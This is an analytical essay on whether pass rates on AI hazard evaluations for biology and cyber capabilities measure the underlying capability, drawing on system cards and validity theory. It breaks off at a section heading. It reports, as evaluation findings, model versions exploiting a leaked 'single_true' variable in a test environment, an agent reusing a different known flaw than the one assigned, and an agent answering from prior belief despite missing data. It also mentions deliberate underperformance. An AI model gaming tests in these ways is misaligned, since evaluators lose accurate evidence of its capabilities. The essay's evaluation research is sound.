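# When a Correct Answer Shows a Dangerous Capability: Pass Rates, Stated Reasoning and Construct Validity

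## What a pass rate on a hazard evaluation is supposed to show

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as coaching a novice through work with a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run such tests on their own models before release, and nonprofits, security firms and government institutes run others. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of attempts whose final answer or end state the scorer accepts. Developers compare the pass rate with a threshold to help decide which safeguards the model needs.

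The test questions matter only as a measure of an underlying capability, and a model can reach an accepted answer without having that capability. It may guess, recall the question from its training data, pick up a cue in the wording or break a rule of the task.

The following question is invented and harmless but otherwise typical of biology tests. A student copies a plant gene by PCR, a standard method for multiplying a stretch of DNA. The expected band appears in every sample lane on the gel, but also in the lane for the no-template control, a tube to which the student added everything except plant DNA. What most likely caused the band in the control lane: (a) the temperature was too high, (b) plant DNA got into one of the reagents, (c) the enzyme had lost its activity, or (d) the gel ran too long? A model answers (b), which matches the answer key. Its explanation is that the control tube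 contains no primers (the short pieces of DNA that start the copying), so nothing can multiply in it, and the band must be stray plant DNA.

The model's answer is right, but its explanation is wrong. The control does contain primers, and a trace of stray DNA shows up as a band because it is copied. A student who followed the explanation would leave the primers out of the next control and get a clean lane however contaminated the reagents were. The scorer still records a pass. That pass may be fairly good evidence of how the model will do on similar multiple-choice questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could rescue a stuck experiment.

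### Formats and scores

Hazard evaluations use multiple-choice questions, open questions with short written answers, and agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools and the scorer checks the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released in September 2026, includes examples of all three formats. For biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set a threshold for each based on the performance of human experts.

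| Test | Format | Expert line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions; select every true statement out of four to ten | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short written answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions; one of four choices | 80% (experts' most common answer) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
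| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short written answers | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The question format affects how much a single pass can show. A blind guess succeeds one time in four on the tacit-knowledge questions. On the virology set it succeeds at most about one time in fifteen, because even a question with four statements allows fifteen selections and the scorer gives no partial credit. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so it also computes an upper bound, shown in the last column, that counts every refusal as a success. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adjustment alone, equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions, raises Astra's score above the expert line.

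Agent tasks leave much less room for luck. ExploitGym, one of the cyber tests that OpenAI used, has 869 challenges in which the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test environment generates a new secret string that the model can obtain only by running its own code on the target, and the scorer checks for that string.

Evaluators often let a model try a task more than once and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is accepted. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. An evaluator who has run n attempts and seen c of them succeed can estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With one success in ten attempts, the estimated pass@4 is 40%.

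The argument for counting the best of several tries is that real attackers have multiple opportunities. For this reason, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model whose weights Meta published, used pass@10 for cyber tasks. The model had ten fifteen-minute attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. It solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, or 25%. On a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reported pass@4 rates of 99.2% for Astra and 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

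Pass@k also inflates the score when a model can pass without the skill being tested. Random guessing on a four-choice question gives a pass@10 of 94%. On an agent task, a model gets full credit if even one of ten runs reaches the goal by a forbidden route. So pass@k is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could get out of a model only when an attempt is unlikely to be accepted without the skill.

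### From score to safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development. In biology, High means that a model can give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat. Astra scored above the expert line on three of the four tests in the table (on one only after the adjustment for refusals), and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For Critical, OpenAI ran four other tests, in which the model predicts the outcomes of laboratory experiments, and Astra scored below the line on all of them.

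In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Preliminary scores led OpenAI to announce, while Astra was still unreleased, that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. Before settling on that level, OpenAI also had its own experts supervise Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating-system kernel, but did not allow them to contribute ideas. OpenAI uses both methods because, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, automated tests keep up with frequent releases while expert-led "deep dives" check that those tests measure the right things.

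Anthropic's cutoffs are less firm than OpenAI's. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic calls some test scores "notable", including those above 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On SecureBio's virology questions, the notable level is the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. OpenAI based its cutoff for this test on the same expert results but used roughly the 80th percentile.

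Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and applied the matching protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls and security against theft of the model's weights. Its conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2 relies much more on human assessment. Experts who worked through weapons scenarios with the model found that it offered few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

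Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, a class that carries heavier obligations, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning*. They warn that the classification could become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

The weight a high score should carry in such decisions is open to dispute. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews the practice of eight developers for the research institute Epoch AI. It concludes that poor performance on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good performance is "highly ambiguous". One of its examples is ProtocolQA, whose designers planted errors in published laboratory protocols. Such errors may not resemble the ones people make, and a real attacker could look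 up the correct protocol. OpenAI's change from multiple choice to written answers makes guessing harder but does not address either objection.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards in 2025, because nobody could rule out the danger. Under such a precautionary rule, an inflated score errs on the side of safety, although it means that some legitimate biologists' requests are refused. An inflated score does more harm when a developer or regulator uses it to estimate how fast a capability is growing, or to distinguish a model that can do the work from one that has only been exposed to the test.

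### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have debated this sort of inference for about seventy years. They call the capability that a test is designed to measure the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs from criteria, which testers can observe directly. For example, accuracy on a given set of 60 troubleshooting questions is a criterion, while the ability to get a novice's failed experiment working is a construct. A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what the tester observed. Success at mathematical olympiad problems is decent evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

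In one of Anthropic's hazard evaluations, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic says it is increasingly concerned that the results are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic scorer may pass a design that would not work and reject an approach that might. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

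How to close the gap depends on what one thinks validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) contrasts three views of validity.

The oldest account is the network account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things (the "nomological network" of Freiesleben's title). A tester validates a measure by checking that those relations hold. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same thing, with the real-world outcome they stand in for and with theoretically related abilities, but not with abilities the theory keeps separate.

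An evaluator who followed Cronbach and Meehl would conclude little from the PCR pass alone. She would ask whether models that pass this question can also say what goes into a no-template control, whether they do well on open-ended versions, and whether their scores correlate with results at the bench and not only with skill at following answer formats. In the biology table, Astra scores below the expert line on a test of troubleshooting published protocols but above it on a similar test with unpublished ones. One model's results cannot show how two tests correlate, but a pattern like this across many models would need an explanation, and Freiesleben admits that there is no simple way to find it. Either test may be poor, or troubleshooting may not be the single ability the theory assumed.

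Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted the question of validity from the construct to whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from a score and do with it. For the PCR pass, the evaluator would have to argue that because the model gave an accepted answer, it tends to answer such questions correctly, and that it can therefore troubleshoot real protocols. The evaluator would then have to argue that a novice who used the model would get further than with a search engine, and that the developer should therefore restrict access. Each step needs its own support. The wrong explanation leaves the first step largely intact but weakens the second, from answering questions to troubleshooting real protocols. Critics such as Denny Borsboom complain that this account makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of using the test, that it is no longer clear where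 validity is established. Freiesleben adds that the account gives little help in working out what the construct is.

Borsboom's own account, published with two colleagues in 2004, is the most demanding. It holds that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this view, the evaluator must find out whether an ability to troubleshoot or something else produced the answer (b). Freiesleben thinks the account is hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular place, not for anything as broad as reasoning.

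Freiesleben favors the network because it requires no belief in hidden attributes and explains meaning more fully than Messick and Kane do. But his argument concerns broad, human-like capabilities such as reasoning, whereas hazard evaluators already have a decision to make. Freiesleben grants that the inferential tradition is more useful for considering the legal and ethical consequences of a score. For a decision about safeguards, Kane's chain of steps therefore seems the natural framework, with Cronbach and Meehl's correlations as a way to test some of the links.

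Neither frame settles whether the capability produced a particular pass, because both concern patterns of scores and how people use them. Whether it did is a causal question, and an evaluator can ask what would have had to be different for the answer to be wrong without accepting all of Borsboom's realism.

### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of how far benchmark designers consider construct validity. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

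Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching against a key was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. Exact matching would have marked the PCR answer correct without taking its explanation into account.

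These figures describe academic benchmarks up to 2024. Bean and colleagues note that their search misses tests that companies release without peer review, and many hazard evaluations are of that type. Their coding also involved a fair amount of judgement. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement corrected for chance averaged .524, which is moderate. The 2026 safety documents do better than the reviewed papers, at least on statistics. Anthropic gives confidence intervals for its virology scores. Meta gives them for its chemical and biological tests, and warns that they combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from the variation between a model's repeated answers. Such intervals cover only sampling error, so they would not widen if half the accepted answers came with explanations like the one about missing primers.

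### Evidence about how the answer came about

The missing information is what test theorists call response-process evidence, which is evidence about how a test-taker arrived at an answer. With people, it comes from asking them to think aloud, from their written working or from the time they take. Bean and colleagues come close to this idea when they write that, for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct.

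For language models, the most accessible evidence is text. A rationale is any written justification of an answer. It may be a chain of thought, which the model writes as it works toward its final answer, or an explanation it gives with or after the answer. Agent tasks also produce a transcript, the full record of a run, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

Two cases in the Astra document show how such records can help readers interpret a score. In one test, the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one would, but some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from a variable in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI's staff found the leak by analysing transcripts, and it contributed to their decision to retire the test. The leak did not raise Astra's published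 score, which was 0.0%, but if the score had been high, readers could not have detected the leak from the score alone.

The other case comes from ExploitBench, where the model receives the description and the repair of a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and has to build an attack on the unrepaired version. Astra scored 100%. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used that instead. OpenAI took this as a sign that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the score. Whether the pass is spurious depends on the construct. The pass is no evidence that the model can turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack, but it is good evidence that the model can break into an engine that nobody has updated, which would be useful to some attackers. ExploitGym would not count such a pass, because its scoring rule requires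 both the secret string and confirmation from a second AI system that the attack went through the intended flaw.

### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

An evaluator who reads rationales as well as answers can sort every attempt into one of four categories, by whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is sound. Reasoning is sound if its steps are correct and support the answer.

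| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | The model picks (b) and explains that the primers in the control copied a trace of stray plant DNA. This is the pass that the evaluator hopes for. | The model picks (b) and claims that the control has no primers. This is an unsound pass, which many papers call a false positive. |
| **Answer wrong** | The model describes the contamination correctly and then writes (c) by a slip, or the key itself is wrong. The pass rate understates the capability. | The model blames a worn-out enzyme and picks (c). The capability is probably absent, unless the model is underperforming on purpose. |

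A plain pass rate adds up the top row without separating sound passes from unsound ones. It overstates the capability if unsound passes are common and understates it if sound failures are common. The two errors can also cancel, leaving the pass rate about right for reasons unrelated to the test's quality.

The table is limited because it relies on the rationale being a record of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and sound reasoning can be unfaithful. Suppose a typist left a full stop after option (b) only, and the model's choice depended on it. The model might still write a textbook account of primers and stray DNA in which an expert grader would find nothing to correct. The pass would appear to belong in the top left cell, but the model would have used a shortcut, which is a route to an accepted answer that does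 not involve the construct.

The opposite combination, a faithful text and unsound reasoning, is just as possible. In the opening example, the false claim about primers may really have led the model to choose (b). In that case the model passed by luck, and a question on which the same false claim leads to a wrong option would reveal this.

But the false claim may not have influenced the choice. The model could have settled on (b) from a lot of accurate text about contaminated controls and then written a poor justification for it. In that case, an evaluator who threw out the pass would be discarding evidence of a real capability. A biologist can tell from reading the explanation that it is wrong, but not whether the false claim led the model to its answer.

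## Correct answers without the capability, and how changing the input reveals them

An evaluator who wants to know what produced the answer (b) can ignore the model's explanation, change the question, and just compare the answers. She could rewrite the question so that the band vanishes from every lane of the gel, including the plant samples. Contamination would no longer explain the result, so a model that still picks (b) probably didn't use the description of the gel to answer the original question. She could also delete the question and show only the four options, or delete the options and see what the model writes.

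Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, explain why one run can never show whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents could produce the same complete record, with identical reasoning, tool calls and answer, but when the data change, one follows the new data and the other repeats its old answer. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score.

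There are five common shortcuts, and each has a test that needs no reasoning text.

| Shortcut | What the model relies on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A lucky guess | Compare the score with that of random guessing |
| Option cues | The length or wording of the choices | Hide the question, or score each option separately |
| Recall of a published item | The question and its answer in the training data | Transform the item so that the remembered answer is wrong |
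| Recognition of a name | Knowledge about a named gene, drug or disease | Replace the name with a code and keep the data |
| Simple statistical features | One property that tends to go with the right answer | Try a crude rule that uses only that property |

Agents can also look up an answer or exploit the scorer, which evaluators look for in transcripts.

### Chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance of guessing correctly is c, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (s − c)/(1 − c). A score of 55% on four-option questions gives k = (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40, so the model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses another 15% correctly.

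The formula assumes that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and then picks one of the other two at random, scores 50% on average. The formula credits it with a third of the answers, although it can't identify any of them outright. The formula also counts everything above 25% as knowledge, including points that come from the other shortcuts, so the corrected score is usually still too high.

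Guessing is much less likely to succeed on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Astra scored 55.78%. The test was built by SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 problems from their own laboratory experience, and SecureBio dropped the ones that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The questions also have an open form, but developers often use the "select all that apply" format, in which a single wrong or missing selection fails the whole question.

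The chance of a lucky guess is at most one in 15, with four statements, and falls to one in 1,023 with ten, because n statements allow 2ⁿ − 1 selections. Even if every question had only four statements, correcting for guessing would lower Astra's score only to about 53%, whereas it lowers nearly the same raw score on an ordinary four-option test to 40%.

This format also detects some false beliefs that a single-choice question misses. If the PCR question used it, one statement could be that the control contains no primers. The model in the opening example would presumably select that statement along with the correct one about stray DNA, and so fail the question.

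All-or-nothing scoring also penalizes partial knowledge heavily. A model that judges each of six statements correctly 90% of the time gets the whole question right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), if its errors are independent. On the same assumptions, SecureBio's virologists, who averaged 22.1%, would have judged about 78% of the individual statements correctly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions of a newer version of the test. The best still scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for the experts. Guessing cannot produce a score like that, but the score doesn't rule out the other four shortcuts.

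### Cues in the answer options

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a widely used public test of hazardous knowledge, has a more forgiving multiple-choice format, with one right answer out of four. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*; the current version has 3,668. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they chose knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of what an attacker would need. Like Ho and Berg after them, they trusted low scores more than high ones, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

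A high score may not even show that the model knows the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice the chance level. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, which is unlikely to have memorised the answers because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

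All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so something in these questions leads different models to the same correct option. O'Brien and colleagues removed all 405, which left 868.

They also built a second version that never shows the options together. The evaluator gives the model only the question and computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This method does not work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so they left out 197 and kept 1,076.

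O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether filtering dangerous biology out of the training data prevents a model from learning it, so they needed cleaner tests. They trained small models from scratch, one on all the data and others on filtered data, and compared their scores.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
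| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Removing the 405 questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points. Corrected for chance, the score falls from 37% to 24%, so about a third of the model's apparent knowledge disappears. The filtered models lose five to seven points and still score 34% on the remaining 868 questions. On the version that never shows the options together, they score at about chance level, which suggests that much of their above-chance performance on the 868 questions depends on comparing the options.

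The results on the 405 removed questions complicate this reading. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on these questions and by less than nine on the others, but a model's knowledge of biology should make little difference if surface cues alone give the answers away. One removed question is about the role of an influenza virus's copying enzyme. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only one that accurately describes how the virus copies itself, so a model with some knowledge of virology could pick it without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' procedure therefore seems to remove a fair amount of material that tests real knowledge along with the cues.

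In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to separate shortcuts from answers a model reaches by working out the missing question. They show a model only the options, ask it to pick one, and then ask it to guess the question. If the guess matches the real question, the model has more or less solved the problem as intended. They count a shortcut only when the model picks the right option but guesses the wrong question. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with a human annotator 82% of the time. Their audit covered general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, so it doesn't show how many of the 405 WMDP questions would count as shortcuts under this stricter definition.

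Cues matter less for the scores of stronger models. For its 2026 report, Meta tested four models on all 1,273 biology questions, and they scored from 78.1% (Code World Model) to 86.4% (Llama 4 Maverick). Even if each model had answered all 405 removed questions correctly, its score on the other 868 would still have been between 68% and 80%. Such models may find cues in those 868 that the three screening models missed, but only a great many cues could explain scores that high.

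Dropping the options altogether removes the cues they give, but the score may then fall because the model refuses to answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote WMDP as open questions and gave both versions to two small models. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. When given options, they were right about as often on the questions they refused in open form as on the others. In one of the models, the choice of letter forms within a few middle layers, and the signal that normally leads to a refusal never builds up. O'Brien and colleagues' second version avoids both problems, since the model writes nothing that could be a refusal.

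### Recall of a published item

Once a test is online, developers may train on it without meaning to. To check whether items are online, Balepur and colleagues search the web for each question together with its answer, and a language model judges whether the item appears in the results. By this measure, 47% of TruthfulQA, a popular test built around common misconceptions, is online. The check is rough, since even the best combination of search engine and judge agreed with human annotators 71% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the search missed pages that people could find.

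A model does not necessarily remember an item that was available to it. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) had nine models predict properties of molecules from three datasets that were all public before 2018. The largest models' solubility predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.85 to 0.90 without any examples to learn from, but the researchers found no evidence that the models were reproducing stored values. They checked their method for detecting this on atomic masses and boiling points from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen, and on a dataset that appeared after the models' training. Apparently a model can learn how solubility depends on structure without memorizing the measured values.

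Busch and colleagues also transformed the items so that a remembered value would be useless but the problem would stay equally hard. They multiplied every value by −1 and rescaled the results to 0–100, and in the strictest conditions they replaced the symbols in the molecular notation with arbitrary characters. The models received examples in the new form, so they could still work out the relationship. The designer of a hazard evaluation can similarly change a quantity or an observation so that the old answer becomes wrong, as in the version of the PCR question where every lane is blank.

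### Recognition of a named entity

The name of a gene or drug can be enough for a model to answer correctly. Brilli and Georgila (2026) examined this in *Identity or Evidence?* with a drug development benchmark of 286 items, each pairing a gene that a drug acts on with a disease. The model, Claude Opus 5, receives a dossier of genetic evidence and predicts whether a programme that completed Phase II trials, the middle stage of clinical testing, advanced further.

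With the names visible, the model's accuracy was 0.783. When codes replaced the names and every number in the dossier stayed the same, accuracy fell to 0.531, compared with 0.521 for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy was highest, at 0.836, when the model had the names but no dossier. With the names hidden, the model's average stated confidence was 0.639, well above its accuracy.

The model may use general biology to judge from the names whether a drug is likely to work, or it may have memorised which programmes succeeded. To find out, Brilli and Georgila withheld the dossier and, instead of requesting a prediction, asked the model how many programmes there had been for each pair of gene and disease and how far they had got. The model could reply that it did not know. It gave a substantive answer about the outcome for 238 pairs, with an accuracy of 0.836 (the match with the earlier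 figure is a coincidence). Its predictions without the dossier had an accuracy of 0.849 on the same pairs, a difference well within sampling error.

The recalled and predicted answers also agreed on 93.7% of the pairs. This matters more than their similar accuracies, because two unrelated methods can easily be right equally often. The published figures imply that both answers were wrong on about 30 pairs, compared with about six if the errors had been unrelated.

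This is good evidence that a model could pass the benchmark from memory, without the dossier, but weaker evidence that this model did. A model asked for a record can make a plausible guess and present it as a recollection, and the two answers would then agree because both were predictions. The number of programmes helps to rule this out, because biology does not determine it. On the 218 pairs where the model gave a number, its number correlated with the true count at 0.654, and the correlation held among pairs of similar prominence. The model also claimed to recognise 73.4% of the benchmark's pairs but only 6.3% of pairs that do not appear in the database.

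Even so, nobody can show that a particular prediction came from memory. Brilli and Georgila tested whether the model's predictions were more accurate on the pairs it recognised, and found no significant association. Codes also stop the model from using general medical knowledge, because they hide which disease it is dealing with. Brilli and Georgila tried describing each gene by its function instead, but a model could identify the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions. The cleanest test would use outcomes from after the model's training, but this dataset has none.

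Names matter much less when the prompt contains the information needed to answer. Brilli and Georgila took 96 questions from LitQA2, a test of reading scientific papers, and supplied the relevant passage. With the whole passage, accuracy was 0.990 whether or not the names were visible. When they blacked out two thirds of the words, hiding the names lowered accuracy from 0.865 to 0.771, and when they blacked out all of them, it lowered accuracy from 0.531 to 0.396. In another task, the prompt gave little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, and hiding the name lowered accuracy from 0.742 to 0.082, roughly the chance level.

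Zhang and Li went further by changing the evidence itself in 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. They made several versions of each data file. One kept the evidence but shuffled the order of cells and genes, another removed the evidence, and a third reversed it so that a different answer became correct. A correct answer counted as "evidence-grounded" only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data, but only 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded.

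Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from the data. In one run, the agent had to name this gene. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway as the only option left, and got full marks on the benchmark.

Because each question has several versions, the researchers can sort the correct answers by how the agent probably reached them. If the answer changes both when the evidence is removed and when it is reversed, the agent derived it from the data. If it changes only when the evidence is reversed, the agent probably ruled out the other options. If it changes in neither case, the agent probably recalled it. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs in which the agent followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data,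 but when they could see the names they often preferred what they already believed. The sample is small, however. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided from the supplied data by a simple statistic, and in four of those the data did not support the official answer.

The effect of hiding names is hard to predict. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports noticeable losses on the medical questions of MedQA and small ones on several other benchmarks, and the number of names in a question does not explain the difference. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's answers change. In a cancer analysis in *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), hiding the names changed 16% of a model's top 20 drug targets, but the model recovered exactly as many previously validated targets.

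### Simple statistical features

Option length is one feature that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with the construct. Evaluators can find others by checking how often a crude rule based on a single feature is right. Brilli and Georgila's dossiers include a flag for orphan status, which regulators grant to programmes for rare diseases. A rule based on that flag alone was right on 58.2% of the 286 pairs, against about 52% for always choosing the more common outcome. A classifier trained on the dossier's 17 genetic features, without the flag, scored only 49.5%.

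An evaluator who did not know about the flag might take a score of 58% as modest skill at genetic reasoning. The comparison also makes the experiment with hidden names harder to interpret. A model that scores 0.531 on the dossier alone may be bad at genetic reasoning, but the dossier seems to contain little that even a trained classifier could use. Brilli and Georgila accept this point and, for the same reason, conclude little from the improvement in accuracy when they deleted the dossier.

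A successful rule shows that a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it. With the names hidden, Claude Opus 5 did worse than the orphan flag would have done on its own, so there is no sign that it relied on the flag. An evaluator has to remove or disguise a feature to find out whether a model uses it. Busch and colleagues describe earlier work by Joe and colleagues in which models calculated the weight of a molecule from its written formula. The models were almost perfect, but they failed when the task called for a simple mathematical transformation of the weight. One explanation is that they had been using something like the length of the formula.

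### Which shortcuts count

One objection to discounting passes because of how the model produced them is that an attacker can use a correct answer whether the model reasoned its way to it or remembered it from a paper. On this view, an evaluator who discounts those passes is ignoring evidence of danger.

The objection is weak for guesses and most option cues, because an attacker with a failed experiment does not have a set of four options that includes the correct answer, or a cue such as that answer being longer than the rest. Knowledge that rules out wrong options is more useful, because people with a practical problem often have a shortlist of explanations. In the PCR example, a model that could reliably exclude a worn-out enzyme would save the student some time.

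Whether a recalled answer shows the capability depends on the construct, as it did when Astra reused an old browser flaw. Li and colleagues divide the biological threat from AI into wider access to existing threats and access to new areas of biology. Anthropic's two thresholds make a similar distinction, with CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with developing new ones.

If the worry is access to hazardous knowledge, the evaluator should be looking for a model that has memorised the relevant facts. Testing only recall is therefore not much of a defect in WMDP for this threat, although *SciHazard* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises it for doing so. What the model remembers still matters, because knowing why a control lane lights up can help with many experiments, while knowing that the answer to a particular question is (b) helps no one. An evaluator can tell which of these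 the model has learned by rewording the question and changing the order of the options.

Recall is also weaker evidence of a dangerous capability when the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a search tool probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool without the model. The same reasoning applies to remembered facts that a short search would turn up, and it supports SecureBio's decision to drop questions that non-experts could answer online. The argument has limits, though, because a model can bring together scattered facts that a novice would not know to search for. SecureBio suspects that models beat individual virologists on its test in this way, having absorbed something like the consensus of the field from papers, forums and patents.

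Studies with people suggest that novices lack more than access to information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. In another, with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they brought modest gains on intermediate steps. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to treat a pass based on recall as evidence that the model can inform an attacker, and to look for separate evidence that the attacker could then do the work.

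If the worry is that a model will solve new problems, recall should not count at all. Someone developing a new agent needs answers that are not in the literature, and remembering how old drug programmes turned out does not show that a model can predict the next one. Zhang and Li's reversed data resemble this situation quite closely, because new research sometimes produces results that contradict the textbook. A model that gives the textbook answer anyway would score well on the benchmark but mislead the person relying on it.

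The same pass can therefore count towards one threshold and not the other. Suppose a model answers a question about a known virus correctly, but gives the same answer when the evaluator reverses the data. The evaluator could reasonably count the pass towards CB-1 if the information is hard enough to find, but she should not count it towards CB-2, however expert the answer looks.

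## Grading the written reasoning with experts and rubrics

Changing the input shows whether a model's answer depends on the question, but it doesn't test the explanation that comes with the answer. The student with the contaminated PCR would act on that explanation as much as on the letter (b). The evaluator needs someone who knows the field to read and judge the explanation.

Science teachers faced the same problem long before language models. In the 1980s the Australian educator David Treagust developed two-tier tests, in which pupils choose an answer to each item and then a reason for it. The wrong reasons usually come from misconceptions pupils have voiced in interviews. A pupil gets credit only if both choices are right, so with four options in each tier, a blind guess succeeds one time in sixteen instead of one in four. A second tier for the PCR question could include the reason "the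 control contains no primers, so the band must be stray plant DNA". The model in the opening example would presumably choose that reason and fail.

A list of reasons can contain its own cues, though, and recognising a good reason is easier than producing one. Asking the model to write its reason avoids both problems, but someone must then grade the text.

### How the grading works

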